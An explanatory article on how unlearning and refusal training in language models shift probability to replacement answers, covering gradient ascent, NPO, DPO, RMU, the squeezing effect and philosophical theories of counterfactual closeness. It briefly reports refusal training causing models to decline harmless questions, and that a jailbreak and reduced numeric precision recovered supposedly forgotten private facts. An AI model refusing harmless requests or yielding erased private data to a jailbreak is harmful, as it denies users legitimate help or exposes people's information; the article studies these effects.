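# Choosing the replacement behaviour when a model is trained to stop doing something

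## What does training a model to stop involve?

Developers often want a finished AI model to stop doing something. A person may demand that a company delete their data, or a safety team may find that a chatbot gives usable instructions for making a weapon. Retraining the model from scratch without the offending material usually costs too much, so developers train the existing model a little further.

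A model that stops giving one answer to a question has to give some other answer. The *unwanted output* is the answer, image or behaviour that developers want to stop, and the *replacement* is the output, label or internal state that training puts in its place. Some developers choose the replacement carefully, while others leave it unspecified. Either way, the replacement affects what the model learns and can change its answers to questions that weren't in the training.

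### Probabilities that sum to one

A language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write this as

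$$p(y \mid x;\theta)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x \circ y_{<t};\theta)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer of *T* tokens, and *y* with the subscript "<*t*" is the part of the answer already written. The small circle joins two pieces of text, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

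The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so training that makes one answer less likely must make at least one other answer more likely. This happens whether or not anyone has chosen what should replace the unwanted answer.

A small example makes this concrete. Someone asks a model what a certain invented author writes, and only four answers are possible:

| Answer | Probability |
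|---|---|
| "true crime" (unwanted) | 0.60 |
| "fantasy" | 0.25 |
| "detective fiction" | 0.10 |
| "romance" | 0.05 |

The trainers want the model to stop answering "true crime", so up to 0.60 of probability will move to other answers. The model's second most likely answer is "fantasy", but most people would say "detective fiction" is the closest in meaning, since it is also about crime. A real model has far more possible answers, including refusals and gibberish, which the example leaves out.

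Researchers commonly use invented authors to test whether a model can be made to forget facts. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) uses a benchmark called TOFU, which consists of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers first train a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. Because the authors do not exist, the researchers know exactly where in its training data the model learned about them.

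### How training moves the probabilities

In *supervised fine-tuning*, trainers supply prompts together with the answers they want, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to answer *y* given prompt *x*. The loss is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as it approaches zero. With natural logarithms, an answer with an initial probability of 0.60 has a loss of 0.51, and one with an initial probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.00. The loss has no term for the unwanted output, so fine-tuning on a replacement makes the unwanted output less likely only because the probabilities of all possible outputs must sum to one.

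Training on *preference pairs* does mention it. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as preferred and one as rejected. The best-known method for using such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad s(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

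The formula gives each answer a score, *s*, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model in training and its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The score is positive if the answer has become more probable since training began and negative if it has become less so. The formula subtracts the score of the rejected answer, *y_l*, from the score of the preferred answer, *y_w*, and multiplies the difference by β, a number the trainers set to control how closely the model must stay to where it started. The function σ converts the result to a number between zero and one, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that number, averaged over all pairs. The loss is small when training has made the preferred answer much more probable relative to the rejected one.

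Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and it changes them more when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model's text to degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even when both become less probable. At the start both ratios equal one and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, if the preferred answer then falls to half its original probability and the rejected answer falls to a tenth, the loss drops to 0.62. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reports that this pattern occurs in practice. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to outputs that are not in the training data, but Lambert describes the practical effect as poorly understood.

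*Reinforcement learning* works from answers that the model itself writes. A reward function, often a second model that people have trained on human preferences, scores each answer, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Without a restraint the model can drift into text that scores well and reads badly, so practitioners subtract a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

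The first term is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and is zero when the two agree. In this form, it penalises the new model most heavily for giving high probability to answers that the starting model made very unlikely.

The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO. In that solution, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(*r*/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep the same ratio of probabilities. If the reward is lower for one answer and equal for all the others, the probability that answer loses is divided among the others in proportion to their starting probabilities.

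Some evidence suggests that the source of the training answers matters. Lambert describes a 2026 study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that a model's loss of old skills tracked its drift from the starting model very closely, with an R² of 0.96. Reinforcement learning caused less drift than supervised fine-tuning. The researchers attributed the whole difference to training on the model's own answers, and found that pushing the model away from wrong answers had no discernible effect. If this is right, a replacement that the model might have written anyway could cause less drift, and so less loss of old skills, than one from outside.

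All three methods work on outputs. Trainers can also work on a model's *activations*, the vectors (long lists of numbers) that each layer produces between the prompt and the final probabilities. They can write a loss that pushes activations towards a chosen vector. They can also change the activations while the model runs and leave the parameters alone, which is called *steering*.

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes how Farrell and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small second network, to split a model's activations into separate features. They picked features that were often active on text about biological weapons and seldom active on other text. Each time the model ran, they set those features to a fixed negative value and fed the altered activations back into the model.

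### What developers try to stop

*Unlearning* has two meanings that people often confuse. The first is changing a trained model so that it no longer shows the influence of certain training data, called the *forget set*. The rest of the training data is the *retain set*. The goal is to match the *retrained model*, the one that the same training would have produced without the forget set. The second meaning is changing a model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge, wherever the knowledge came from. WMDP, a well-known benchmark for this second kind of unlearning, tests whether a model has become worse at answering questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

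Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for the data sense. They imagine that a model's makers trained it on worked mathematical solutions they had no right to use. If the model later fails on the questions in that collection, the unlearning will look successful on a simple test. But the model may solve other hard problems with a skill it gained from those solutions. In the data sense, unlearning should remove that skill too, unless a model retrained without the solutions would have had it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) also treats the term as a name for two distinct problems and argues that researchers should state which one they mean.

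The dispute affects how the replacement is chosen. In the data sense, there is a fact about what the model should give instead, even if it is hard to find out, but in the knowledge sense somebody has to decide what the replacement should be.

*Refusal training* teaches a model to decline harmful requests or, in newer practice, to give a safe completion, which helps as far as a safety policy allows. Here too, someone has to decide how much the model should withhold. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should not help with bombs ought to withhold only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry as well. A wrong decision causes *collateral damage*, the loss of behaviour that trainers wanted to keep. In refusal training, this typically means that the model declines harmless questions.

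*Concept erasure* is a similar process for models that generate images from text. Developers may want such a model to stop drawing weapons or imitating a living artist's style. *SELECT* (2025) describes erasure as redirection, so the developer must first choose a replacement concept, called an *anchor*, for the model to produce when prompted for the erased one. One part of the loss trains the edited model to treat the erased concept as the original model treated the anchor, and the other preserves the model's behaviour on all other concepts.

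Developers use steering against both unwanted knowledge and unwanted behaviour. It differs from other methods in that the change happens while the model runs.

### Four ways to supply a replacement

The simplest methods supply no replacement. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by increasing the loss on the forget set, which makes the unwanted answers less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the rejected half of the DPO loss, and its updates shrink as the unwanted answer becomes less probable. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, count the lack of a replacement as a weakness because it leaves trainers with little control over the result. The equivalent for image models, which *M-ErasureBench* (2025) calls anchor-free erasure, steers generation away from a concept without naming a substitute.

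Trainers can also use the same kind of response for every prompt. Yuan and colleagues describe a common recipe that relabels each question in the forget set with a random pick from 100 phrasings of "I don't know", so the wording varies but doesn't depend on the question. The refusal can be the target answer in supervised fine-tuning or the preferred answer in a preference pair, with the unwanted answer as the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues consider a clear refusal friendlier to users than an unpredictable output. Mekala and colleagues object that a stock phrase is very unlike what the model would otherwise have written, so training has to change the parameters more drastically to produce it.

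Their own method, AltPO, matches the replacement to the prompt. They instruct the model to rewrite each unwanted answer with different facts, then train it on pairs in which the rewritten answer is preferred and the original rejected. For the invented author, the replacement might be "detective fiction". They use several rewrites per question so that the model does not become confident in any one of them. Ye and colleagues point out a drawback of training on made-up answers, which is that they are falsehoods when the subject is a real person.

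The model's own probabilities can determine a matched replacement, so nobody has to judge what is similar. Ren and colleagues describe a loss by Cha and colleagues that lowers the probability of the unwanted token and raises that of whichever other token is currently most probable. In the example, that token would be "fantasy".

Anchors in image models are usually matched replacements. *M-ErasureBench* gives the example of redirecting "weapon" to "tool". *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) follows an explicit rule. To erase a style, it redirects "a painting by [artist]" to "a painting". To erase an object, it redirects to the next broader category or, if there is no clear one, to something of the same kind that looks distinctly different.

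The remaining option is a random internal state. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) picks a random vector *u* once, scales it by a constant *c*, and trains the model so that its activations at a chosen layer move towards *cu* whenever the prompt concerns the forget set. A second loss term keeps the activations for other prompts close to their original values. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classes both RMU and gradient ascent as "untargeted", since neither specifies any text. The label is fair for the text, but RMU does specify an exact replacement for the activations, though nobody can tell from it what answer the model will give. Training a model to give a fixed refusal instead specifies the text and leaves the activations open.

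Any of the four replacements could make "true crime" rare in the example, and a test of that answer alone could not distinguish them. But each may teach the model something quite different, which may not be what its trainers meant. A model that has learned to answer "I don't know" may do so for this one author or for authors in general. A model that has learned to answer "detective fiction" may have lost a fact or gained a false one.

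## What does a model say instead when no replacement is given?

Gradient ascent, the simplest recipe for unlearning, needs only the text that a model should stop producing. Raising the training loss on that text amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where *D_f* is the forget set and π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the unwanted answer. Since the original training lowered the loss on these examples, raising it again should roughly undo what they taught.

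The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so this loss can always fall further and training has no natural end. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, ran gradient ascent alone on the TOFU benchmark and saw what they call catastrophic collapse. The model briefly behaved more like the retrained model, but then its performance on other tasks dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish. They trace the collapse to the size of the updates, because an example the model forgot long ago still moves the parameters by about the same amount at every step.

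Their remedy was NPO, the DPO loss without its preferred answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log\big(1+r^{\beta}\big)\big],\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *r* is the unwanted answer's current probability divided by its starting probability. This loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient ascent update with a weight on each example, equal to 2*r*^β / (*r*^β + 1). The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. With β at 0.1, it is still 0.89 when the answer has a tenth of its original probability, and 0.18 when it has a ten-billionth. A drop that large is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a long answer is a product of dozens of factors. As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier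 whose examples have little in common, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters' distance from their starting values grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

The weight changes the size of each step, not its direction. On any single prompt, NPO should therefore move the lost probability to much the same answers as gradient ascent, only more slowly.

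### The arithmetic of one step

A language model computes a score *z* for each option, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose, as a simplification, that training could adjust each score freely. In a real model the scores all depend on shared parameters, which matters later. Call the unwanted answer *u*. The logarithm of its probability is *z_u* minus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. The slope of this quantity is 1 − *p_u* with respect to the answer's own score, and −*p_j* with respect to the score of any other answer *j*. Gradient ascent on the loss moves each score against its slope, so one step of size η gives

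$$z_u \leftarrow z_u-\eta\,(1-p_u),\qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j+\eta\,p_j \quad (j\neq u)$$

The unwanted answer's score falls by the step size times one minus its probability, and every other answer's score rises by the step size times its own probability. Answers that were already more probable therefore gain more, regardless of what they mean.

Each new probability is the old one multiplied by *e* raised to the change in its score, then rescaled so that the new probabilities sum to one. The table shows this calculation for the invented author from the previous section, with a step size of 1.

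| Answer | Start | One step against "true crime" | Five steps against "true crime" | One step against "romance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "true crime" | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.004 | 0.71 |
| "fantasy" | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.934 | 0.21 |
| "detective fiction" | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.045 | 0.07 |
| "romance" | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.016 | 0.01 |

After one training step against "true crime", the other three answers are all more likely, and "fantasy" has gained about three quarters of the probability that "true crime" lost. With further steps, the probability of "detective fiction" rises to 0.14 and then falls. After five steps it is less than half its starting value, although "detective fiction" is the closest answer in meaning to "true crime" and nobody trained against it.

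In the last column, "romance" started at only 0.05 and lost about 0.04, yet "true crime" gained 0.11. The rest of that gain came from "fantasy" and "detective fiction". Both of their scores rose, but after rescaling, an answer gains in this case only if its score rose by more than about 0.43, and only the score for "true crime" rose that much.

Conditioning would instead remove "true crime" and share its probability among the other three in proportion to their existing probabilities, giving "fantasy" 0.63, "detective fiction" 0.25 and "romance" 0.13. This would require all three scores to rise equally, whereas gradient ascent raises the score of the most probable one the most.

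### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this pattern the *squeezing effect*. For a classifier with a softmax output and fixed internal features, they proved that a step of gradient ascent always lowers the probability of the answer it acts on and always raises that of whichever other answer was most probable beforehand. The effect on the remaining answers depends on the starting probabilities. If these are all equal, the other answers all gain equally. The more unequal they are, the more the most probable other answer gains. The squeezing effect is also stronger when the unwanted answer was already improbable.

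*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren's 2025 doctoral thesis, gives the intuition. Training can make an answer less probable by lowering its score or by raising the total in the softmax denominator. The exponential function is steepest where scores are highest, so raising the top score increases the total faster than raising any other.

Unlearning usually begins with an answer that the model has memorised and gives a high probability, as in the table's first step. If training succeeds, the answer becomes improbable, and every further step resembles the one against "romance". DPO often starts with improbable answers, because the answers in its preference pairs tend to come from people or other models.

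Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in language models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs and, for 500 of the prompts, tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answer, including the pair itself, rephrasings of both answers, answers to other questions and random strings of words. Nearly all of them became less probable, eventually even the preferred answers, a problem discussed in a later section. But the log-probability of the top-ranked token at each position, summed over an answer, rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. This rise shows that the model's predictions became much sharper, but it doesn't identify one answer that gained, because the top-ranked tokens can change during training. Ren and Sutherland suggest that such sharpening may be why models sometimes repeat phrases after long preference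 training.

Oddly, their theory also implies that making the rejected answers more probable before training against them should help. They fine-tuned a model on both answers in each pair and then ran DPO as usual. The other answers lost probability more slowly. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's text to that of a normally trained one in 69 per cent of comparisons, and Claude did in 60 per cent. Before DPO, it had won slightly under half. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, likewise traces the problem to rejected answers that are already very unlikely. It attributes the problem to DPO not limiting how hard it pushes against these answers, rather than to preference training in general.

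In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that squeezing also occurs in reinforcement learning, at the level of whole answers. Reinforcement learning should be less prone to it, since it penalises answers that the model wrote itself, and a model seldom writes answers to which it assigns very low probability. The team trained models on mathematics problems with a reward for correct solutions. On their account, probability taken from unlikely wrong solutions goes mostly to the solution the model would write if it always chose its most likely token, so the model tries fewer alternative approaches.

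They support this by counting the contest problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts, a number that did not rise steadily with training. This is weak evidence for squeezing in particular, because other causes of narrowing could produce the same result. Somewhat better evidence comes from their remedy, which alternates reinforcement learning with stages that train the model towards its own less probable solutions. On one set of contest problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 63 per cent within 128 attempts, ten percentage points more than with reinforcement learning alone.

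### Rephrasings and gibberish

Each answer in the table states something different, but a real model's probable answers include many wordings of the same fact, such as "She writes true crime" and "Her genre is true crime". If training suppresses one wording, the most probable alternative may well be another wording of the same fact.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, found that models trained with NPO can restate a fact in different words. Asked which language an invented author writes in, the original model replied that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, it replied, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original wording had dropped to 0.06, so anyone testing only for that wording would have concluded that the model had forgotten the fact.

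To check whether this was typical, they sampled many answers from the original model, sorted them by probability and had another language model rate how close each was in meaning to the unwanted answer. The most probable answers were also the closest in meaning. These answers gained probability during NPO training and kept it, whereas under gradient ascent they gained probability at first, before it collapsed along with everything else. Models' answers after NPO also stayed closer to the forgotten facts than a retrained model's answers did.

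Li and colleagues therefore also suppress the answers closest to the unwanted one. One version of their method spreads the penalty at each position across the unwanted token and the tokens the model currently ranks highest. A slower, more thorough version has the model write its own confident answers to each prompt and adds them to the forget set. In both versions, the unwanted answer and its likely rephrasings lost probability together. Neither version names a replacement, so the probability still shifts to whichever remaining outputs the model favours, though these are now further from the forgotten fact.

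Gradient ascent typically produces something worse than a rephrasing. In the same study, a model trained this way answered a question about the professions of an author's parents with the word "always", repeated hundreds of times. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, report strings of "at" from models trained by gradient ascent or NPO. They explain the decline as a "probability seesaw" with two stages. In the first, training pushes down the top token and the second most likely token replaces it, which may reveal the same private detail. In the second, training pushes down each new top token in turn, until the probability lies on more or less random tokens. They saw the first stage in Llama 2 after NPO and the second after gradient ascent. In Gemma, which began with a single dominant token, suppression led directly to a flatter spread over random tokens.

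The first stage fits the squeezing effect, but the second doesn't. A word such as "always" starts with almost no probability as an answer about someone's parents, so under the softmax arithmetic it should stay improbable. It doesn't, probably because the scores of all tokens depend on shared parameters. Training against thousands of tokens at once changes those parameters, and large enough updates can damage the model's ability to produce grammatical sentences. If this explanation is right, the softmax account describes early training and the gentler methods, but becomes unreliable once the model begins to break down.

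Common tests can miss the breakdown. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and lower scores normally count as better. Xu and colleagues measured 8.60 for the original model's answers and 1.33 after gradient ascent, because endless repetition is easy to predict. Three volunteers rated the fluency of the same kinds of model at 1.02 out of 5 after gradient ascent and 1.18 after NPO, against 5.00 for the original. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, still fell only from 45 to 44 per cent, since a model can rank four options correctly even when it can no longer write a sentence about them.

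### Uses of suppression, and ways to limit the harm

Sometimes the form of the new answer hardly matters. A developer who wants a model to be useless to someone making a weapon may not mind if it responds with nonsense. Suppression also spares developers the work of writing replacements. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues found that NPO cut biology accuracy from 64 to 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It also cut MMLU accuracy from 58 to 44 per cent, a heavy loss for other users. Their more thorough method cut biology accuracy to 26 per cent and kept MMLU accuracy at 54 per cent.

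Two common safeguards act on prompts outside the forget set. One adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and the other penalises drift from the starting model on retain-set prompts. Zhang and colleagues expected a retain loss to protect other abilities and were surprised that it also improved forgetting. Raising its weight from 0 to 2 made the model more like the retrained model on the forget set. Above 2 the resemblance weakened, possibly because the retain loss began to outweigh NPO. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts that fill them, so the model writes fluent sentences with wrong details.

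Xu and colleagues compared both safeguards on KnowUnDo, a set of synthetic questions about private information. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and had another language model rate the fluency of Llama 2's answers about the facts it was supposed to forget.

| Training | Share of unwanted facts forgotten | Share of other facts kept | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.90 |
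| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.01 |
| Gradient ascent with drift penalty | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.20 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| NPO with drift penalty | 0.82 | 0.35 | 4.65 |
| ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 | 4.94 |

Neither safeguard fixed gradient ascent. The drift penalty restored NPO's fluency, but the model then revealed more of the private facts. With only a retain loss, NPO produced almost unreadable text both here and on TOFU. Zhang and colleagues had obtained fluent answers on TOFU from the same model with the same two losses. The difference presumably comes from settings such as the learning rate, which suggests that the benefit of a retain loss is fragile.

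ReLearn, Xu and colleagues' own method, supplies a replacement. A language model writes relevant but vague answers, and the model being trained learns them through ordinary fine-tuning. When asked how fans can contact someone, the trained model mentions "conventional electronic communication channels" instead of the email address it gave before. ReLearn also uses both safeguards and mixes in general questions, so the replacement may not explain all of its lead.

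ReLearn's forgetting was also harder to undo. When Xu and colleagues stored the parameters in a less precise number format, the forgetting rate fell by 9.7 per cent for gradient ascent and 18.2 per cent for NPO, and some private details came back. ReLearn's rate rose by 1.4 per cent. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, also recovered facts from the gradient ascent and NPO models but did not weaken ReLearn's forgetting.

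## What makes one alternative closer than another?

For the invented author, "fantasy" is the nearest alternative to "true crime" by the model's probabilities, while "detective fiction" is the nearest in meaning. The choice of nearest replacement therefore depends on how closeness is measured.

Philosophers faced this problem when studying *counterfactuals*, sentences about what would be the case if something false were true. Their theories show what different measures of closeness imply and where those measures fail, but they don't settle which replacement to use in training.

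### Closest possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 explained counterfactuals using *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could be. Halpern (2018) summarises the idea in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*: "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if B is true in all the worlds where A is true that are closest to the actual one. Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, give the example of a wet match. To judge whether it would light if it were dry, we consider the worlds most like ours in which it is dry. If the match is also defective, it is defective in those worlds too, and doesn't light.

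Stalnaker assumed that each supposition has a single closest world. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) describes this with a selection function, which takes a world and a supposition and returns one world where the supposition is true. If the supposition already holds at the starting world, the function returns that world.

Lewis allowed two alternatives to be equally close. Suppose the invented author writes true crime, and that worlds where she writes detective fiction and worlds where she writes fantasy are tied as the closest alternatives. On Lewis's account, it is then false that she would write detective fiction if she didn't write true crime, and also false that she would write fantasy. It is true only that she would write one or the other. Stalnaker's account doesn't allow ties, so one of the two genres must be the one she would write.

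Lewis's full definition also covers suppositions with no closest world, where for every world that fits, another fitting world is closer. Girard and Triplett (2016), in *Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning*, exclude such cases by making the limit assumption. The problem can't arise when the list of answers is finite.

### The nuclear button

The account depends on what "similar" means, and the everyday sense causes problems. In 1975 Kit Fine considered the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust". The sentence seems true. But a world where Nixon pressed the button and a small fault stopped the launch looks far more like ours than a world destroyed by nuclear war. If that similarity makes it the closest world where he pressed the button, the sentence is false.

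Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied that the similarity used to evaluate counterfactuals need not match people's offhand judgements of similarity. He imagined a world with deterministic laws and a fully working launch system, where Nixon never presses the button. He then compared four kinds of world where Nixon does press it. Lewis used "miracle" to mean an event that breaks the laws of the starting world.

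| World | Miracles | Match with the starting world |
|---|---|---|
| War: the missiles launch | One tiny one, such as a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain | Perfect until just before the press, then hardly any |
| Lawful: events lead to the press without any miracle | None | Never perfect, even in the remote past |
| Lost signal: the signal vanishes on its way to the rockets | Two tiny ones | Perfect until just before the press, then approximate |
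| Cover-up: the signal vanishes, and so does every trace of the press | One tiny one and one vast one | Perfect except for a short time around the press |

If the sentence about Nixon is true, the war world must be the closest. Lewis worked backwards from this requirement to a ranking of what matters, from most to least important:

1. avoiding large, widespread and varied miracles
2. making the region of space and time where the facts match perfectly as large as possible
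3. avoiding even small, local miracles
4. approximate similarity of facts, which has little or no importance.

The cover-up world is less close to the actual world than the war world is because it requires a vast miracle, and the lawful world is less close because it never matches the actual world perfectly. The lost-signal world matches perfectly for as long as the war world does, but it needs one more miracle. Life there goes on much as it actually did, but that similarity is only approximate and so hardly counts.

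Lewis openly used judgements about which counterfactuals are true to work out the similarity measure, and he expected the measure to change with context. For example, he thought it could be right to say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in command in the Korean War, or that he would have used catapults, but not both at once. The answer depends on whether the speakers hold fixed the weapons of the 1950s or the ones Caesar knew. Lewis also thought that some resemblances don't matter at all. For instance, the ratio of vowels to consonants has no bearing on how alike the writings of Wittgenstein and Heidegger are.

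This flexibility protects the theory from Fine's objection, but the theory predicts little until someone supplies a measure of closeness. Halpern and Moses wanted to use counterfactuals to design communication protocols. They complain that anyone with a concrete problem must specify the closest worlds, and that the philosophical literature offers no guidance on how to do so.

Some theorists reduce the need for such judgements. Girard and Triplett keep Fine's ordering of the worlds and add a list of facts that must stay the same. If the list includes "no miracle stops the launch", the lost-signal worlds are excluded and the holocaust follows. But the list can be too long. The logician Georg Henrik von Wright, writing about preferences, proposed holding fixed everything that a statement doesn't mention. In the Nixon case, that would include the fact that no missile was launched. This leaves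 no worlds where he presses the button, so the sentence is true only because there are no such worlds in which it could be false.

A retain set in unlearning is analogous in that it also lists things that must not change. If it includes too much that is closely connected to the unwanted fact, such as the titles of the author's true-crime books, no replacement will be consistent with everything the model has to keep.

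Another approach is to use a causal model, in which the modeller writes an equation for each variable. For example, one equation might say that a forest fire starts if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match. To work out what would have happened without lightning, the modeller fixes that variable at "no" and solves the remaining equations, so the fire depends only on the arsonist. Halpern proved that causal models without feedback correspond exactly to one class of closest-world models. The equations determine which worlds count as close, so the modeller has to know which variables depend on which but doesn't need a separate measure of similarity.

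### Do similarities add up?

Lewis described overall similarity as the result of many particular similarities and differences. Morreau (2010) argues in *It Simply Does Not Add Up* that there is no good way to combine them.

The choice is easy when one alternative is at least as close as its rivals in every respect, but this is rare. Letting the majority of respects decide can fail to pick a closest alternative, as Morreau shows with three people who might each be the one most like you. In one respect the order, from most to least like you, is Alfie, Bozo, Coco. In another it is Bozo, Coco, Alfie, and in a third it is Coco, Alfie, Bozo. Alfie then beats Bozo in two respects out of three, Bozo beats Coco in two, and Coco beats Alfie in two, so nobody is closest overall.

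We can avoid the circle by ranking the respects by importance and using lower ones only to break ties. But the top respect then becomes what Morreau calls a dictator, because the slightest advantage in it outweighs any differences in the others. He also quotes Paul Horwich's complaint that Lewis's own criteria have no plausibility apart from the sentences they were designed to make true.

Morreau's general argument adapts a theorem about voting that Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Kroedel and Huber, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, who apply the same theorem, set out four conditions that a rule for combining similarities ought to meet:

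- If one world is closer than another in every respect, it is closer overall.
- The overall comparison of two worlds depends only on how those two compare in each respect, and not on any other world.
- The rule works for every possible combination of orderings.
- No single respect always overrides the others.

With three or more worlds, no rule meets all four conditions. Kroedel and Huber note that Lewis's ranking breaks the last condition if he meant it as strict priorities, because avoiding vast miracles then always takes precedence. They add that he may not have meant it that way.

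They are less pessimistic than Morreau about the consequences. Arrow's theorem applies when each respect only ranks the worlds, and they propose also recording *how much* closer one world is than another. Morreau had anticipated part of this reply by proving that degrees don't help if each respect has its own arbitrary zero and unit, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do. So the scales must have something in common, such as a unit.

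The dispute is mainly about whether shared units exist. Morreau asks how much warmer a person would have to become to make up for being slightly less like you in weight, and doubts that even a rough answer exists. Kroedel and Huber attribute such puzzles to ordinary vagueness. Morreau's doubt is hard to dismiss for everyday questions about what might have been. An engineer has an easier task, because a measure built for one purpose can use weights chosen for that purpose.

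The four-answer example shows the same difficulty. "Detective fiction" is closest to "true crime" in subject. True crime is non-fiction and none of the three alternatives is, so they tie on that criterion. "Fantasy" is closest if closeness means how readily the model would produce the answer. Software that scores the similarity of two texts with a single number combines many such criteria, with weights that may not suit the purpose.

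### Conditioning and imaging

A language model starts from a spread of probability over many answers, so the question is how to change the whole spread. Lewis described two ways to do this in 1976, in a paper on the probability of conditional sentences. *Conditioning* on a supposition *A* removes the worlds where *A* is false and rescales the others so that they sum to one:

$$P(w\mid A)=\frac{P(w)}{P(A)}\quad\text{for each world } w \text{ where } A \text{ is true}$$

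*Imaging* moves the probability of each excluded world to the closest world where *A* is true:

$$P_A(w)=P(w)+\sum_{w'\notin A,\;\sigma(w',A)=w}P(w')$$

Here σ(*w*′, *A*) is the closest world to *w*′ where *A* is true, and the sum runs over the excluded worlds whose closest such world is *w*. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *Imaging Uncertainty*, repeat Lewis's illustration. Three worlds each have a probability of one third, and the supposition rules out the third world, which is most like the second. Conditioning gives the two remaining worlds one half each, whereas imaging leaves the first at one third and raises the second to two thirds.

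Lewis wrote about suppositions, not training, but his two rules also apply to the invented author if we treat each answer as a world. The supposition is that the answer isn't "true crime". Imaging also requires a judgement about which other answer is most similar to "true crime", and here we judge that to be "detective fiction".

| Answer | Start | Conditioning | Imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| "true crime" | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
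| "fantasy" | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| "detective fiction" | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| "romance" | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.05 |

Lewis pointed out that conditioning and imaging each make the smallest possible change, but in different senses. Conditioning keeps the proportions among the permitted worlds, so "fantasy" remains two and a half times as probable as "detective fiction". Imaging changes those proportions but moves no probability further than necessary.

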